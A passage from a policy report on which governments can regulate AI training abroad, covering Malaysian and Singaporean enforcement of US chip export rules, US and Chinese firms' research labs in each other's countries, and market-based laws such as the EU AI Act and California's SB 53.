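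The delay probably matters more than the insurance. At a rate of 0.5%, insuring the first stage of Stargate UAE would cost about $38 million a year. Based on the Carnegie Endowment's estimate of the cost of delay at American sites, a 200-megawatt site that opened six months late would lose over $500 million. The commercial case depends heavily on how long the war continues to slow construction. OpenAI may want the site for access to Gulf customers and investors, whatever the return on the building.

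A government that wants to bind its own labs could object that the July rule gave approval without asking for much in return. The companies could have built the same data centres while being required to report large training runs, keep encryption keys at home and let American inspectors visit. BIS will have another chance to set such conditions if G42 has not become an American company by 6 April 2027, because G42 must then apply again. The approvals for OpenAI and the other seven American companies have no expiry date.

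## What host states want and what they can enforce

At a press conference on 12 November 2026, Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said he had no plans to investigate Megaspeed's subsidiary Speedmatrix. If it had bought the chips for its own data centres, he said, "I cannot see what law that we need to use", according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). Twelve days later, after American rules had changed but Malaysian law had not, his ministry announced that every data-centre operator in the country would get official advice to shut Speedmatrix out.

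A home government that hopes for a host's help needs to know whether the host's law forbids the conduct, whether its officials could detect it, and whether the country gains by ignoring it. The answers can differ depending on what is done with the same server. Malaysia, for example, requires a permit to send a server to Shanghai but has no law against letting engineers in Hangzhou log in to it.

### What Malaysian law covers

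Teoh (2026) explains in *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling* that Malaysia does not require a licence to import AI chips. But since July 2025, anyone sending an advanced American chip abroad has needed a permit under the Strategic Trade Act of 2010, Malaysia's export-control law. The government announced the permit requirement ten days after Bloomberg reported that Washington was drafting chip restrictions on Malaysia and Thailand.

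The permit requirement does not apply to renting, since a rented chip stays in Johor. Malaysia also does not require data centres to disclose their end users. Nvidia asks for more than the government does. Teoh reports that the company requires its cloud partners to supply some information about their customers and to limit Chinese business to 49% of their services.

Officials visit data centres, including those where Speedmatrix was a tenant. On 13 November the trade ministry said it was checking with customs whether any imported chips had since left the country. A list of the chips that had come in would make that check easier, but without an import licence the ministry has no ready-made list.

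Johari wants to collect that information. Under the law he is considering, a company planning a data centre would disclose who will operate it, where it will be and how many GPUs it will bring in. Officials could use the number of GPUs to calculate the largest training run the building could support. But as Johari described the law, the company would not have to name its tenants. The law also might not cover the 55 data centres already operating, out of 117 approved projects.

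### What Malaysia earns from data centres

In 2021 data centres accounted for RM1.25 billion of the investment that Malaysia approved, or 0.4% of the total. In the first nine months of 2026, data centres and cloud computing accounted for RM123.5 billion, or 35.2%, across 86 projects, according to Mustaffa. Companies have promised much of this money but not yet spent it. The boom may have been slowing before Washington acted. Teoh puts the total for the first half of the year at RM95.8 billion, or about RM48 billion a quarter. That leaves about RM28 billion for the third quarter. But approvals vary widely from quarter to quarter, so one low figure is weak evidence of a slowdown.

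The investors come from both sides of the dispute over chips. American companies brought about RM60 billion to Malaysia in those nine months, apparently across all industries. Chinese and Singaporean companies each brought about RM38 billion. The Singaporean figure may include Chinese and American money, because many foreign groups invest in the region through subsidiaries in Singapore.

People in the industry estimate that about half of Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity serves the Chinese market. If that half ran only AI chips, at the same power per chip as in Speedmatrix's lease, it could power about 470,000 H100s. The actual number is probably lower, since many of these buildings also run ordinary websites and online shops.

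The 117 approved projects could eventually draw 23,500 megawatts, nearly 17 times the present capacity. Almost all the income Malaysia hopes to earn from data centres therefore depends on equipment it does not yet have. The government gains a little by overlooking what a current tenant does, but it could lose far more if the United States stopped the next shipments.

### A trade agreement in limbo

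Malaysia has also promised to follow American export controls, in the Agreement on Reciprocal Trade it signed with the United States on 26 October 2025. In the text published by Malaysia's trade ministry, MITI, Article 5.2 requires Malaysia to "align with all unilateral export controls in force by the United States" and to ensure that its companies do not undermine them. The clause on the Entity List is weaker, requiring Malaysia to cooperate "with a view to restricting" its nationals' dealings with listed companies, in a manner consistent with its own law.

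Yin (2025) warned in *Malaysia's Trump Tariff Deal Part II*, written for a Malaysian research institute, that such obligations could erode Malaysia's freedom to set its own policy. That worry may have been premature, because the agreement takes effect only 60 days after both governments certify in writing that they have completed their legal procedures.

In February 2026 the US Supreme Court struck down the emergency tariffs on which the deal rested. Johari then told a newspaper that the agreement was "null and void", according to The Star's *ART is ‘null and void’, Johari confirms after Supreme Court ruling* (2026). His government retracted the declaration the next day and reconfirmed it the day after, according to *The Latest on Southeast Asia* from CSIS, an American think-tank. RANE's *Malaysia, U.S.: Kuala Lumpur Declares Trade Deal Null and Void* (2026) noted that neither side had given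 formal written notice of termination. By July Johari was promising to consult MPs before any decision on ratification, according to The Star's *MPs to be engaged before US trade pact ratification, says Johari* (2026). Article 5.2 is therefore probably not in force.

Both governments still use the agreement in bargaining. On 25 November the US Trade Representative proposed new tariffs of up to 18% on Malaysian goods, citing excess production capacity. Johari told parliament that, with an existing 10% tariff over forced labour, the total could reach 28% (Free Malaysia Today, *US tariff on Malaysian goods could reach 28%, says Johari*, 2026). He argues that the agreement caps the total at 19%.

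The Trade Representative may raise the proposed 18% tariff to as much as 25% if Malaysia's commitments under the agreement prove unsatisfactory, according to Malaysiakini's *'You promised us 19pct'* (2026). One of those commitments is to align with American export controls. The final rates are due in the first quarter of 2027, around the time that data centres with large Chinese tenants must have their American licences. Lax enforcement at a data centre in Johor could therefore raise the tariff on unrelated Malaysian exports, such as furniture.

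### Singapore prosecutes false statements

In February 2025 a minister told Singapore's parliament that the country had no legal duty to enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, though it expected companies to obey them where they applied. Singapore does enforce controls that groups of countries have agreed together. The government kept to this position in a statement on 16 November 2026, when it disapproved of companies that evade foreign laws but threatened action against "those who flout our laws" (quoted in Garekar, 2026, *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*).

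Singaporean prosecutors therefore need a Singaporean offence, and so far they have relied on allegations of false statements. In February 2025 they charged three men with fraud, accusing them of misleading server suppliers about who would end up with the equipment. The investigation that includes Megaspeed also concerns possible false declarations. A company that told its supplier truthfully that it would rent the servers to Alibaba would not have committed this offence.

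Singapore's authorities can compare a company's declarations with its accounts, but they need another government's help to find out where its servers are. Nvidia billed about 18% of its sales in the year to January 2025 to customers in Singapore but shipped less than 2% there. Companies register in Singapore, open bank accounts and sign contracts there for servers that go to Johor, in Malaysia.

Host governments say they received little cooperation. According to Garekar, Singapore's home affairs ministry complained that the US Department of Justice and the FBI did little to help despite repeated requests, especially over Super Micro, an American server maker with an office in Singapore. American investigators may have wanted to protect their own criminal case. Singapore and the United States had worked together at least once, when Singaporean police joined the BIS inspection in June 2025.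 Malaysia, where many of the servers stood, seems to have had little part in the investigation. Its prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, said on 13 November that neither country had sent his government a formal request about Megaspeed.

Singapore would lose more than it gained from lax enforcement. It has few of the chips, so it earns less than Johor from running them, and much of its economy depends on banks and multinationals that need to avoid trouble with Washington. The November rule gives it another reason to be seen as strict, because local operators now need a licence for advanced chips and their American competitors in Singapore generally do not. The government is asking Washington for what it calls "trusted access" for Singaporean companies.

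### What followed the November rule

In the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security warns host governments that it will monitor for "countries that tolerate evasion" and may respond with import restrictions, new chip licence requirements or a lower status in the American export-control system. It could also add people and companies involved in evasion to the Entity List or temporarily prohibit exports to them.

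The summary of the rule does not define what counts as tolerating evasion. A host cannot know how many inspections would satisfy Washington, so it has reason to do more than the rule requires. Import restrictions would also affect much more than data centres. Malaysia tests and packages about 13% of the world's chips, an industry that predates Johor's first AI cluster by decades.

Johari still had questions about the rule when he told operators on 18 November to comply with it. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reports that he asked American officials about licensing and services to third parties. He promised to notify all 117 projects once Washington officially communicated its requirements. Malaysia was by then investigating Speedmatrix after all, according to AsiaOne, though Johari said he had received no evidence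 that tenants had illegally re-exported chips and wanted to see shipping manifests before accusing anyone.

The advice of 24 November to shut out the seven blacklisted companies went further, but Tan describes it as advice. The ministry threatened action only against those who had broken a law, and it named no Malaysian law that forbids renting space to a company on an American list.

Other hosts also chose to cooperate. A Thai vice-minister said Thailand did not want to become a hub for sending American chips on to China and would examine data centres more closely, Ang reports. Indonesia said it was reviewing the rule and asking companies about its effects. The clearest case of a host using its own officers to look for chips on Washington's behalf came earlier in 2026, when Indonesian officials raided the office of Megaspeed's local subsidiary in an inquiry the FBI had requested. They found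 unused server racks without GPUs, which suggests that nobody had ever installed the chips.

Brazil, the fifth country on the list, has less experience with Chinese tenants, but large investments are planned there. TikTok, which ByteDance owns outside the United States, said in December 2025 that it would invest more than 200 billion reais in a data centre in the north-eastern state of Ceará. The exemption for recommender systems could cover much of what TikTok does there, so Brazil may have less to lose from the rule than Malaysia.

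Lenders acted before any of these governments. By 13 November, three days before Washington announced the rule, bankers had told Teoh that about half of the financing deals for planned Malaysian data centres had stalled, and that they expected delays of up to six months. Nvidia's links with Megaspeed had become a public scandal the previous weekend. One banker said that no lender would deal with a company once the United States opened an investigation into it. YTL Power, whose group rented space to Speedmatrix, lost about an eighth of its market value, or RM5.5 billion, in a week.

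Some of the lost business may never have existed. A former manager of a Malaysian project told Mustaffa that up to half of the signed future capacity in South-east Asia might not happen. He said operators had reserved electricity for Chinese customers partly to lock in the price, because the profit could exceed the penalty for not using it. If that was common, the signed contracts overstated Chinese demand, and the rule will cost Malaysia less than they suggest.

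### Whether hosts compete by lowering standards

A country that wants data centres is tempted to ask operators for less information than its neighbours do. Malaysia asked for very little, and its approved data-centre investment grew about a hundredfold in five years while operators did not have to disclose their customers' names. Neighbouring countries also compete for data centres. When Singapore paused new ones from 2019 to 2022 to save land and electricity, much of the overflow went to the Malaysian state of Johor, across the strait.

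But that competition was over land and electricity. The Chinese developers needed chips, electricity and a building that would be ready soon. There is little sign that any of them chose Johor because its AI rules were weaker than those of Singapore or Indonesia, and none of the three had binding rules on training a model.

The rival view is that hosts that depend on American chips will be strict, and the timing of Malaysia's decisions supports it. Malaysia introduced the export permit after a report of coming American restrictions. After Washington tightened the rules, Malaysian ministers opened an investigation they had just ruled out and advised operators to drop tenants whom Malaysian law allowed. Public embarrassment may explain part of this, since the ministry began its customs checks before the rule appeared, but Malaysia was already expecting new American controls by then.

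Dependence did not make Malaysia strict until Washington made specific demands, however. Its data centres needed Nvidia's chips just as much in 2024, when the government had no permit requirement and did not ask about end users. A host in this position does what its supplier asks but has little reason to do more, so it will be strict about smuggling and blacklisted tenants and indifferent to matters its supplier has not raised.

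The country that supplies the chips can also remove one reason for host states to undercut each other. The American licence requirement for large Chinese tenants applies in any data centre in the world. If Malaysia enforces it, a Chinese lab gains little by moving to Japan, where the chips' supplier would need the same licence. But a separate requirement covers all advanced chips bound for the five listed countries, including Malaysia. This puts Malaysia at a disadvantage however strictly it enforces the rules, because an operator in the Philippines can still receive chips for local customers without a licence. The list gives unlisted countries a reason to avoid being added and Malaysia a reason to earn removal.

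Host states can be strict for their own reasons when their own people would be harmed. By late 2024 Johor was rejecting nearly a third of data-centre applications, mainly over their use of water and electricity, without any American threat. Local politicians lose votes over water shortages in Johor Bahru, but probably not over an untested model that a Chinese lab trains nearby and releases in China.

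### Whether a host would enforce a safety rule

The table applies the three questions to Malaysia, using three things that a company might do with chips in Johor.

| Conduct | Does Malaysian law forbid it? | Could officials detect it? | Does Malaysia gain by looking away? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending advanced American chips to China | Yes, without a permit | Partly, through customs checks and site visits | Hardly, since it loses the chips and risks American penalties |
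| Renting 10,000 H100s to Alibaba without an American licence | No | Not from routine reports, which need not name end users | It keeps the rent but risks American penalties |
| Training a model with 10^27 FLOP and no outside test | The rules on chips and data centres do not | Only the number of chips, if the proposed law passes | Yes, since nobody has threatened a penalty |

The hosts' AI policies do little to fill the gap in the last row. Malaysia's 2024 national AI guidelines are voluntary. Its digital minister promised an AI governance bill for 2026, but such a law would help only if it applied to companies that train in Johor and sell elsewhere. Singapore has long preferred voluntary frameworks to a general AI law, although its AI safety institute could examine a model if the developer gave it access. Brazil's Senate passed an AI bill in December 2024, but its text exempted research,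 testing and development before a system reaches the market, so it would regulate finished products but not training runs.

The trade agreement would limit what Malaysia could demand of American labs if it ever took effect. Article 3.4, in MITI's text, bars Malaysia from requiring American companies to hand over source code as a condition of doing business, so it could not demand every American lab's code in advance. A regulator may still require the code for a specific investigation. A testing rule could avoid this limit by requiring access to the model instead, which is what testers usually need.

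Malaysia and Singapore normally refuse formal assistance in a foreign criminal case if the conduct would not be a crime under their own law. If China prosecuted a lab for training an untested model in Johor, and Malaysia had no similar rule, Malaysia would probably have to refuse a request for the data centre's records, even if ministers wanted to help.

Singapore's fraud cases suggest a way around this. A cloud operator could require each large tenant to sign a statement that it has met its home government's testing rules. A tenant that lied to get the chips might then have committed fraud in Singapore, even though Singapore had no testing rule of its own. The home government would still have to persuade operators to require the statement, and someone would have to discover the lie.

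Washington could get most hosts to cooperate by putting a testing requirement into its chip licences. The requirement would then be an export control, which Article 5.2 would oblige Malaysia to follow if the agreement were in force. Malaysia could also face the penalties for tolerating evasion. An ordinary AI safety law passed by Congress would give Malaysia no such reason to cooperate, but Washington would need less help because it could punish the American lab at home. It would mainly want Malaysia to obtain the operator's records and, in an emergency, cut the power.

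Beijing has influence over the Chinese customers of foreign data centres, though it cannot threaten to withhold Nvidia's chips. It could forbid Chinese developers to rent from any data centre that refused to report on their training runs. About half of Malaysia's capacity serves the Chinese market, so many operators there would find that threat hard to ignore. The threat will weaken as the American rule drives Chinese tenants out.

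A host may also have little reason to protect a foreign lab from the lab's home government. France defended Fruehauf-France because more than 600 French jobs depended on it. A training cluster employs few people, and data-centre companies in Malaysia say demand still exceeds supply, so a landlord that lost one tenant might soon find another. Cutting off a lab at Beijing's request could cost Malaysia a few months' rent, much less than it would risk by defying Beijing, a large investor. Hosts are therefore more likely to help than their lack of AI law suggests. Neither Beijing nor Washington is known to have asked a host to stop a training run on safety grounds, so there is no known case to check this against.

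## Research labs that US and Chinese firms run in each other's countries

Microsoft has run a research lab in Beijing since 1998, and Chinese companies have opened several in California and around Seattle. These labs mainly produce ideas and trained researchers, which are harder for a government to count than chips. Unlike a data centre in Johor, which needs few staff, a research lab consists mostly of its staff, who take what they know to their next job.

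### Microsoft Research Asia

Microsoft opened its Beijing lab, now called Microsoft Research Asia, to recruit from what Bill Gates called China's "deep pool of intellectual talent". *Microsoft debates what to do with AI lab in China* (Weise, 2024) reports that the lab hired hundreds of researchers, who pioneered the company's work on speech and image recognition.

In December 2015 four of them published the lab's best-known result, deep residual networks. Image-recognition software passes a picture through a series of layers. The team found that very deep networks did worse than shallower ones, even on the pictures used to train them, although more layers should have helped. They fixed this by adding a shortcut around each block of layers. If x is the block's input, the layers calculate a correction F(x), and the block passes on F(x) + x. When a correction isn't useful, training can push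 it towards zero, so extra depth does little harm. The team trained networks of up to 152 layers this way and won that year's main image-recognition contest. Today's language models use the same kind of shortcut. In 2025 the journal *Nature* ranked the paper the most cited of the century so far.

The lab's alumni include senior leaders at DeepSeek and at SenseTime, a Chinese facial-recognition company, according to *Microsoft retreats in China*, an August 2026 Reuters report in The Standard. Wang Jian, a former deputy head of the lab, founded Alibaba's cloud business.

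Some of the lab's partnerships caused trouble in Washington. In 2018 it co-wrote three papers on AI and facial analysis with researchers associated with a Chinese military university, according to Biometric Update's *Biometric surveillance raises ethics concerns for China-U.S. AI industry sharing*. By September 2023 Microsoft had ruled out such work. Its president, Brad Smith, said in written answers to the Senate Judiciary Committee (2023) that the lab did no joint research with people at Chinese military institutes and gave them no internships or grants. It also refused academic partners from universities on the Entity List, and collaborations in China on sensitive uses such as facial recognition. Smith told lawmakers the same year that Microsoft did no quantum computing research in China.

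Smith said these limits went beyond what US law required, so Microsoft could relax some of them and still comply. Outsiders can check whether Microsoft follows the rule on partners by looking at the names on published papers, but for unpublished work they have to rely on what Microsoft says.

Microsoft has also moved staff from China to Canada. In 2023 it created a lab in Vancouver, which TechNode's *Microsoft to move top AI experts from China to lab in Canada* (2023) describes as aligned with the Beijing headquarters. The move could have affected 20 to 40 staff, according to JW Insights' *Microsoft plans to move top AI experts from China to Canada*. Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, said in January 2024 that there had been no talk of closing the Beijing lab, but two of Reuters' sources later said Microsoft had considered closing it.

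In 2024, Microsoft offered 1,000 engineers across its Chinese operations jobs in the United States and three other Western countries, and about a third accepted, according to Reuters' sources. Earlier reports relayed by TrendForce put the number of offers at 700 to 800. Many senior engineers instead left for Chinese universities and technology companies, where they could do advanced research and stay near their families.

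Microsoft Research Asia is still open in 2026, and its *About us* page lists sites in Beijing, Shanghai, Hong Kong, Tokyo, Singapore and Vancouver. The Beijing operation's last reported size was about 200 people, in January 2024, according to Fudzilla, and departures may have reduced it since. Microsoft has been cutting its other businesses in China. It began laying off hundreds of employees in its cloud division there in June 2026, as Chen (2026) reports in *Microsoft cuts hundreds of Azure jobs in China*, and has closed at least 15 branch offices and joint ventures in five years. IBM shut its whole Chinese research and development division.

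### Chinese labs in the United States

Baidu opened an AI lab in Sunnyvale, California, in 2014 under Andrew Ng, a Stanford computer scientist. The lab worked mainly on speech recognition, and its researchers included Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic. In 2017 it published an early study showing that a model's errors fall predictably as developers add data. American labs later used this relationship to plan much larger training runs, and American companies probably gained more from the research than Baidu did. It is unclear whether the lab still does research.

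Alibaba's research in the US is also hard to trace. In 2017 the company announced the DAMO Academy, a research institute with sites including San Mateo, California, and Bellevue, near Seattle. Recode China AI reported in *Alibaba Qwen's Lead Just Stepped Down* that the institute laid off around 30% of its staff in 2022.

In 2017 Tencent hired Yu Dong, a former Microsoft scientist, to run a lab in the Seattle area and lead research on speech and language (Fortune, 2017). Yu has reportedly left (Pandaily, *Tencent AI Lab Deputy Director Yu Dong Reportedly Departs*). In March 2026 Tencent dissolved its AI Lab, which included the Seattle branch, and moved some of the lab's staff to the team behind its Hunyuan models (Caixin, *Tencent Folds AI Lab Into Hunyuan Team in Major AI Overhaul*, 2026). Tencent may have kept some researchers near Seattle under another name.

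ByteDance does AI research in the United States through its Seed division, which was advertising nearly 100 jobs in San Jose, Los Angeles and Seattle in February 2026 (The Star's *ByteDance building out artificial intelligence team in US* (2026)). The work includes image and video generation, drug discovery, "producing international data" for language models, and research on general intelligence. In October Seed began hiring ten researchers for a new safety team in Beijing, Shanghai and San Jose, and promised the team computing capacity comparable to that of the teams building its best models (AsiaOne's *China's ByteDance sets up AI safety team, launches global hiring drive* (2026)).

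### Sharing technology with a foreign colleague

Under US export rules, if a Microsoft engineer in Redmond shows controlled chip designs to a Chinese colleague on a work visa, this counts as an export to China. Lawyers call it a deemed export, whereas emailing the same designs to Beijing is an ordinary export. For a deemed export, the colleague's most recent citizenship or permanent residency determines the destination country, and US permanent residents and refugees are exempt.

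A similar rule applies in third countries. A researcher who moves from Beijing to Vancouver still counts as Chinese until Canada grants permanent residency or citizenship. Moving therefore lifts the restrictions tied to being in China immediately, but those tied to nationality can remain for years.

The rule affects AI research less than its breadth suggests, because it covers only controlled technology and source code, and most controlled technology in this field concerns making or designing hardware. BIS left deemed exports out of the new licence requirement when it expanded its chip controls in October 2023, and it removed its category for model weights in November 2026. The rules also do not cover published information or basic research that a lab intends to publish, so the four researchers in Beijing could have explained residual networks to anyone.

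ByteDance's San Jose lab can use chips that the company's Beijing staff cannot buy, but it needs a licence to send them controlled technology. A separate Justice Department rule, in force since April 2025, restricts when companies can give Chinese-controlled firms or staff in China access to bulk sensitive data about Americans, such as health records. The rule could limit some of the data work at Seed, ByteDance's AI research team.

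### Money for a company's own lab

Since 2 January 2025 the US Treasury has restricted American investment in Chinese AI. An American investor may not fund a Chinese company to develop a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, or any model for military use or mass surveillance. The investor may fund other models trained with more than 10^23 FLOP but must notify the Treasury.

A company's own lab can fall under these rules too. The Treasury counts a subsidiary that Microsoft incorporates in Beijing as Chinese, because it looks at where a company is incorporated or based as well as who owns it. But the rules exempt money that an American parent sends to its subsidiary for work that is not restricted, or that the subsidiary was already doing before January 2025. Microsoft can therefore keep paying its researchers in Beijing, but it could not fund a new project there to train a model with 10^26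 FLOP.

The thresholds would not have stopped the lab's most influential work. The 152-layer network needs about 11.3 billion multiplications and as many additions, or 22.6 billion FLOP, to process one picture, and roughly three times that to train on it. The team trained for at most 600,000 steps of 256 pictures each, which comes to about 10^19 FLOP. That is one ten-thousandth of the amount that now requires a notice and a millionth of the amount the Treasury prohibits.

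Congress wrote a broader version of the investment limits into law in December 2025 and gave the Treasury 450 days to issue new rules. A 2025 bill from Senator Josh Hawley would go much further by barring American companies from doing AI research in China, but Congress has not passed it.

No equivalent American rule stops Chinese companies from opening labs in the United States. The US government reviews foreign purchases of American companies for security risks, but a foreign company that starts a lab from scratch usually needs no approval.

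### Chinese limits on what leaves the lab

China's export rules apply to technology in China regardless of who owns it, so Microsoft Research Asia may need a Chinese licence to send its own inventions to company headquarters in Redmond. In 2020 the commerce ministry added speech recognition and some recommendation methods to its list of controlled technologies. The draft catalogue of October 2026 exempts published technology, so publishing helps the lab under Chinese law as well as American law.

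A company must pass a Chinese government security assessment before it sends abroad "important data", the ordinary personal data of more than a million people, or the sensitive data of more than 10,000. These limits could keep a dataset in Beijing even when Microsoft is free to send the software that uses it. They may also prevent ByteDance's American researchers from using some of the company's Chinese data.

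### What each government could order

| Order | Microsoft's lab in Beijing | ByteDance's lab in San Jose |
|---|---|---|
| Close the lab | Beijing directly; Washington through Microsoft, probably with a new law or emergency powers | Washington with a new law or emergency powers; Beijing through ByteDance |
| Bar a project | Beijing directly; Washington by refusing an export licence or restricting the parent's funding | Washington if the work falls under an existing restriction; Beijing through ByteDance |
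| Inspect the site | Beijing; Washington only with Beijing's consent | Washington, usually with a warrant; Beijing only with Washington's consent |
| Question staff | Beijing; Washington when they visit, or by subpoena if they are American | Washington, which can subpoena them; Beijing when they return to China |

Washington can also use its position as a customer to influence what US firms do in China. In July 2025 the news organisation ProPublica reported that Microsoft engineers in China were helping to maintain the US Defense Department's cloud systems. Microsoft ended the practice within days. The department could threaten a contract with Microsoft in America, so it didn't need authority over anyone in China.

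Beijing has little financial leverage over Microsoft, which earned only about 1.5% of its 2024 revenue in China. It has much more leverage over the researchers, because China's 2017 intelligence law requires organisations and citizens to help the intelligence services. When a congressman asked Smith in June 2024 whether Microsoft complied with the law, he said "No, we do not" and added that China does not always enforce its laws. National Review's *Microsoft Claims It Is Exempt from China's National Intelligence Law* (2024) quotes Divyansh Kaushik, a specialist in US–China technology competition, who compared Smith's answer to the "dubious assurances" that Huawei and TikTok have given about the same law.

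From January 2021 to December 2022, Microsoft received 25 legal requests from Chinese law enforcement and, Smith told the Senate, rejected them all. Smith also said he had told the Chinese government to sue him rather than his employees. But the requests concerned customers' data, and an intelligence officer who wanted to know about a research project could approach a researcher in Beijing without suing anyone or going through Microsoft's lawyers.

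### Whether the labs train a rival

Critics of Microsoft's Beijing lab have a strong case about the past. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Microsoft Aided an Adversary's AI Ambitions* argues that the lab trained thousands of Chinese scientists and engineers. *Microsoft in China*, by the consultancy Horizon Advisory, calls the company's ties to the country a significant national security risk. After the press reported in January 2024 that Microsoft's leaders were debating the lab's future, Senator Josh Hawley's advice was "Shut it down", according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft's Beijing AI Lab Faces Mounting Pressure Amid US-China Tech War* (2024).

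The careers of the four researchers who wrote the residual network paper give this argument some support. Three of them took their skills to Chinese companies, though anyone in the world could use their method. Jian Sun and Xiangyu Zhang joined Megvii, a facial-recognition company that the US government later sanctioned for helping to repress ethnic minorities, and Shaoqing Ren co-founded a self-driving company. The fourth, Kaiming He, went to Facebook's research lab in California and then to MIT.

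The Dispatch's *Microsoft Issues Warning About Chinese AI That Microsoft Helped Create* goes too far when it cites the lab's nickname, the new "Whampoa Military Academy", as a sign of success at military training. Chinese business writers give that name to any employer that produces many future leaders.

Two-thirds of the engineers who received relocation offers in 2024 stayed in China. If the lab closed now and its 200 researchers chose in the same proportions, about 130 would stay, and most of them would probably work for Chinese universities or companies. Some researchers leave for America without the lab closing. In November 2026 Liu Jing, a senior researcher at the lab, announced a move to the University of Utah, as 张 (2026) reports in *FAST 最佳论文得主、微软亚研刘璟，将入职犹他大学，正招募 PhD 和 RA*.

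China also depends less than it once did on foreign labs to train its researchers. The research group MacroPolo estimated that the share of the world's top AI researchers working in China rose from 11% in 2019 to 28% in 2022. In 2025 Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford's Hoover Institution studied about 200 researchers credited on DeepSeek's papers and found that more than half had never left China to study or work. But this count doesn't measure the influence of Microsoft's lab in China, because a student who interned there for two years would also be counted as never having left.

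Smith defends the lab by saying that it gives Microsoft access to excellent researchers and keeps the company "at the heart of the global tech ecosystem". The residual networks are good evidence for the first claim. The second is harder to test, and the value of that position to the American government depends on what Microsoft's managers learn about Chinese AI that they could not read in a paper. The government may be able to learn more from ByteDance's San Jose lab, because it can subpoena the staff there, who work on a leading Chinese developer's current models.

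Defenders of such labs also hope that they will spread safety practices. ByteDance's new team could do this if researchers in San Jose and Beijing use the same tests and can delay the same models, but the team is too new to have a record. Companies can also exchange safety knowledge without a foreign lab. In October 2026, for example, a delegation from Concordia AI, a safety group based in Beijing, briefed OpenAI's technical staff in San Francisco, as Maxwell (2026) describes in *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks of Advanced AI*.

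### Bound twice or by neither

A lab subject to two governments must follow both sets of rules when both restrict technology transfers. Microsoft's researchers in Beijing may need an American licence to receive chip technology and a Chinese one to send speech technology back. Complying with one government's rules can also break the other's. Trivium China (2025), a research firm, saw signs that Microsoft was tightening its compliance with US sanctions in China as quietly as possible, and warned that Beijing might retaliate. A university that lost a partnership because of this compliance could try to sue Microsoft under China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law.

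Neither government has much control over most ordinary research at these labs. A lab can invent a better training method, publish it and teach it to a hundred interns without a licence from either. Safety testing could also be largely unregulated, because both countries wrote their rules on labs to stop technology, data or money from reaching the other.

The gap between a government's responsibility for a training run and its power to inspect it would matter most if a Chinese lab did a large run in the United States. Suppose both governments had promised outside testing for companies headquartered in their own countries, and ByteDance's San Jose team then rented chips in Virginia and trained a model with 10^27 FLOP. China would be responsible for a run that its officials could not inspect. The United States could send inspectors quickly, but its promise would not cover ByteDance.

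## Rules tied to where a model is sold

A government can regulate the sale of a finished model instead of deciding who is responsible for a training run like ByteDance's in Virginia. Any developer, domestic or foreign, may then offer a model to local customers if it meets certain duties, and it matters little whether the model was trained in Virginia, Johor or Abu Dhabi. Car makers have long worked under such rules. A Korean company must meet European crash standards to sell cars in Germany, but German officials don't need authority over its factory.

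An AI model can do harm abroad before its developer has sold it to anyone, unlike a car in a Korean factory, which cannot hurt anyone in Germany.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT. Under *Article 2*, they apply to any company that places such a model on the EU market, wherever the company is established. The European Commission's *General FAQ* counts offering a model through downloads, cloud services or an API as placing it on the market.

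The duties depend on the size of the training run. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses a systemic risk, meaning it could do large-scale harm. A developer can try to rebut the presumption, and the Commission can put models below the threshold in the same category if they are as capable as the best ones. The threshold is low by current standards. A Chinese firm renting computing power just under the 12 million TPP limit in America's November rule could reach 10^25 FLOP in a little over six months.

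Every provider must document its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. The provider of a model with systemic risk must also test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model and the hardware it runs on. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching 10^25 FLOP or learning that it will. A run of 10^27 FLOP on 100,000 H100s would pass that threshold after about 35 hours, so the Commission could learn of the run more than four months before training ends.

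*Article 54* requires a provider from outside the EU to appoint a representative there before it offers the model. Officials can write to the representative, but the provider is liable for any fines. These can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). For Alibaba, which had revenue of about $137 billion in the year to March 2025, the maximum would be around $4 billion.

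The duties began in August 2025, but the Commission's AI Office could enforce them only from 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to December 2027 and August 2028. It did not change the dates for general-purpose models.

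The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In September a Commission spokesman said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). No fine under these rules is publicly known. The office may also be short of staff, since its evaluation unit reportedly has 36 people (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

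### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. The definition does not depend on where the training takes place. If OpenAI trained such a model in Abu Dhabi, it would have the same duties as if it had used chips in Texas, and California could enforce them easily because OpenAI's headquarters are in San Francisco.

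Those duties are mostly about disclosure. A developer must publish a report on each new model at release and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. The law does not require outside testing of models. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, far less than the cost of a large training run.

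New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The version legislators passed in June 2025 covered models that a developer builds, deploys or operates at least partly in New York, so it would apply to a model from Abu Dhabi once New Yorkers could use the model. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated changes that brought the act closer to SB 53 and gave it the same revenue threshold. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours, and penalties for repeat violations can reach $3 million.

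The Trump administration wants to override state laws of this kind. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to drop a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing them. In December 2025 the president ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and called for a federal law to replace state laws that conflict with his policy. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the president needs Congress or the courts to override one.

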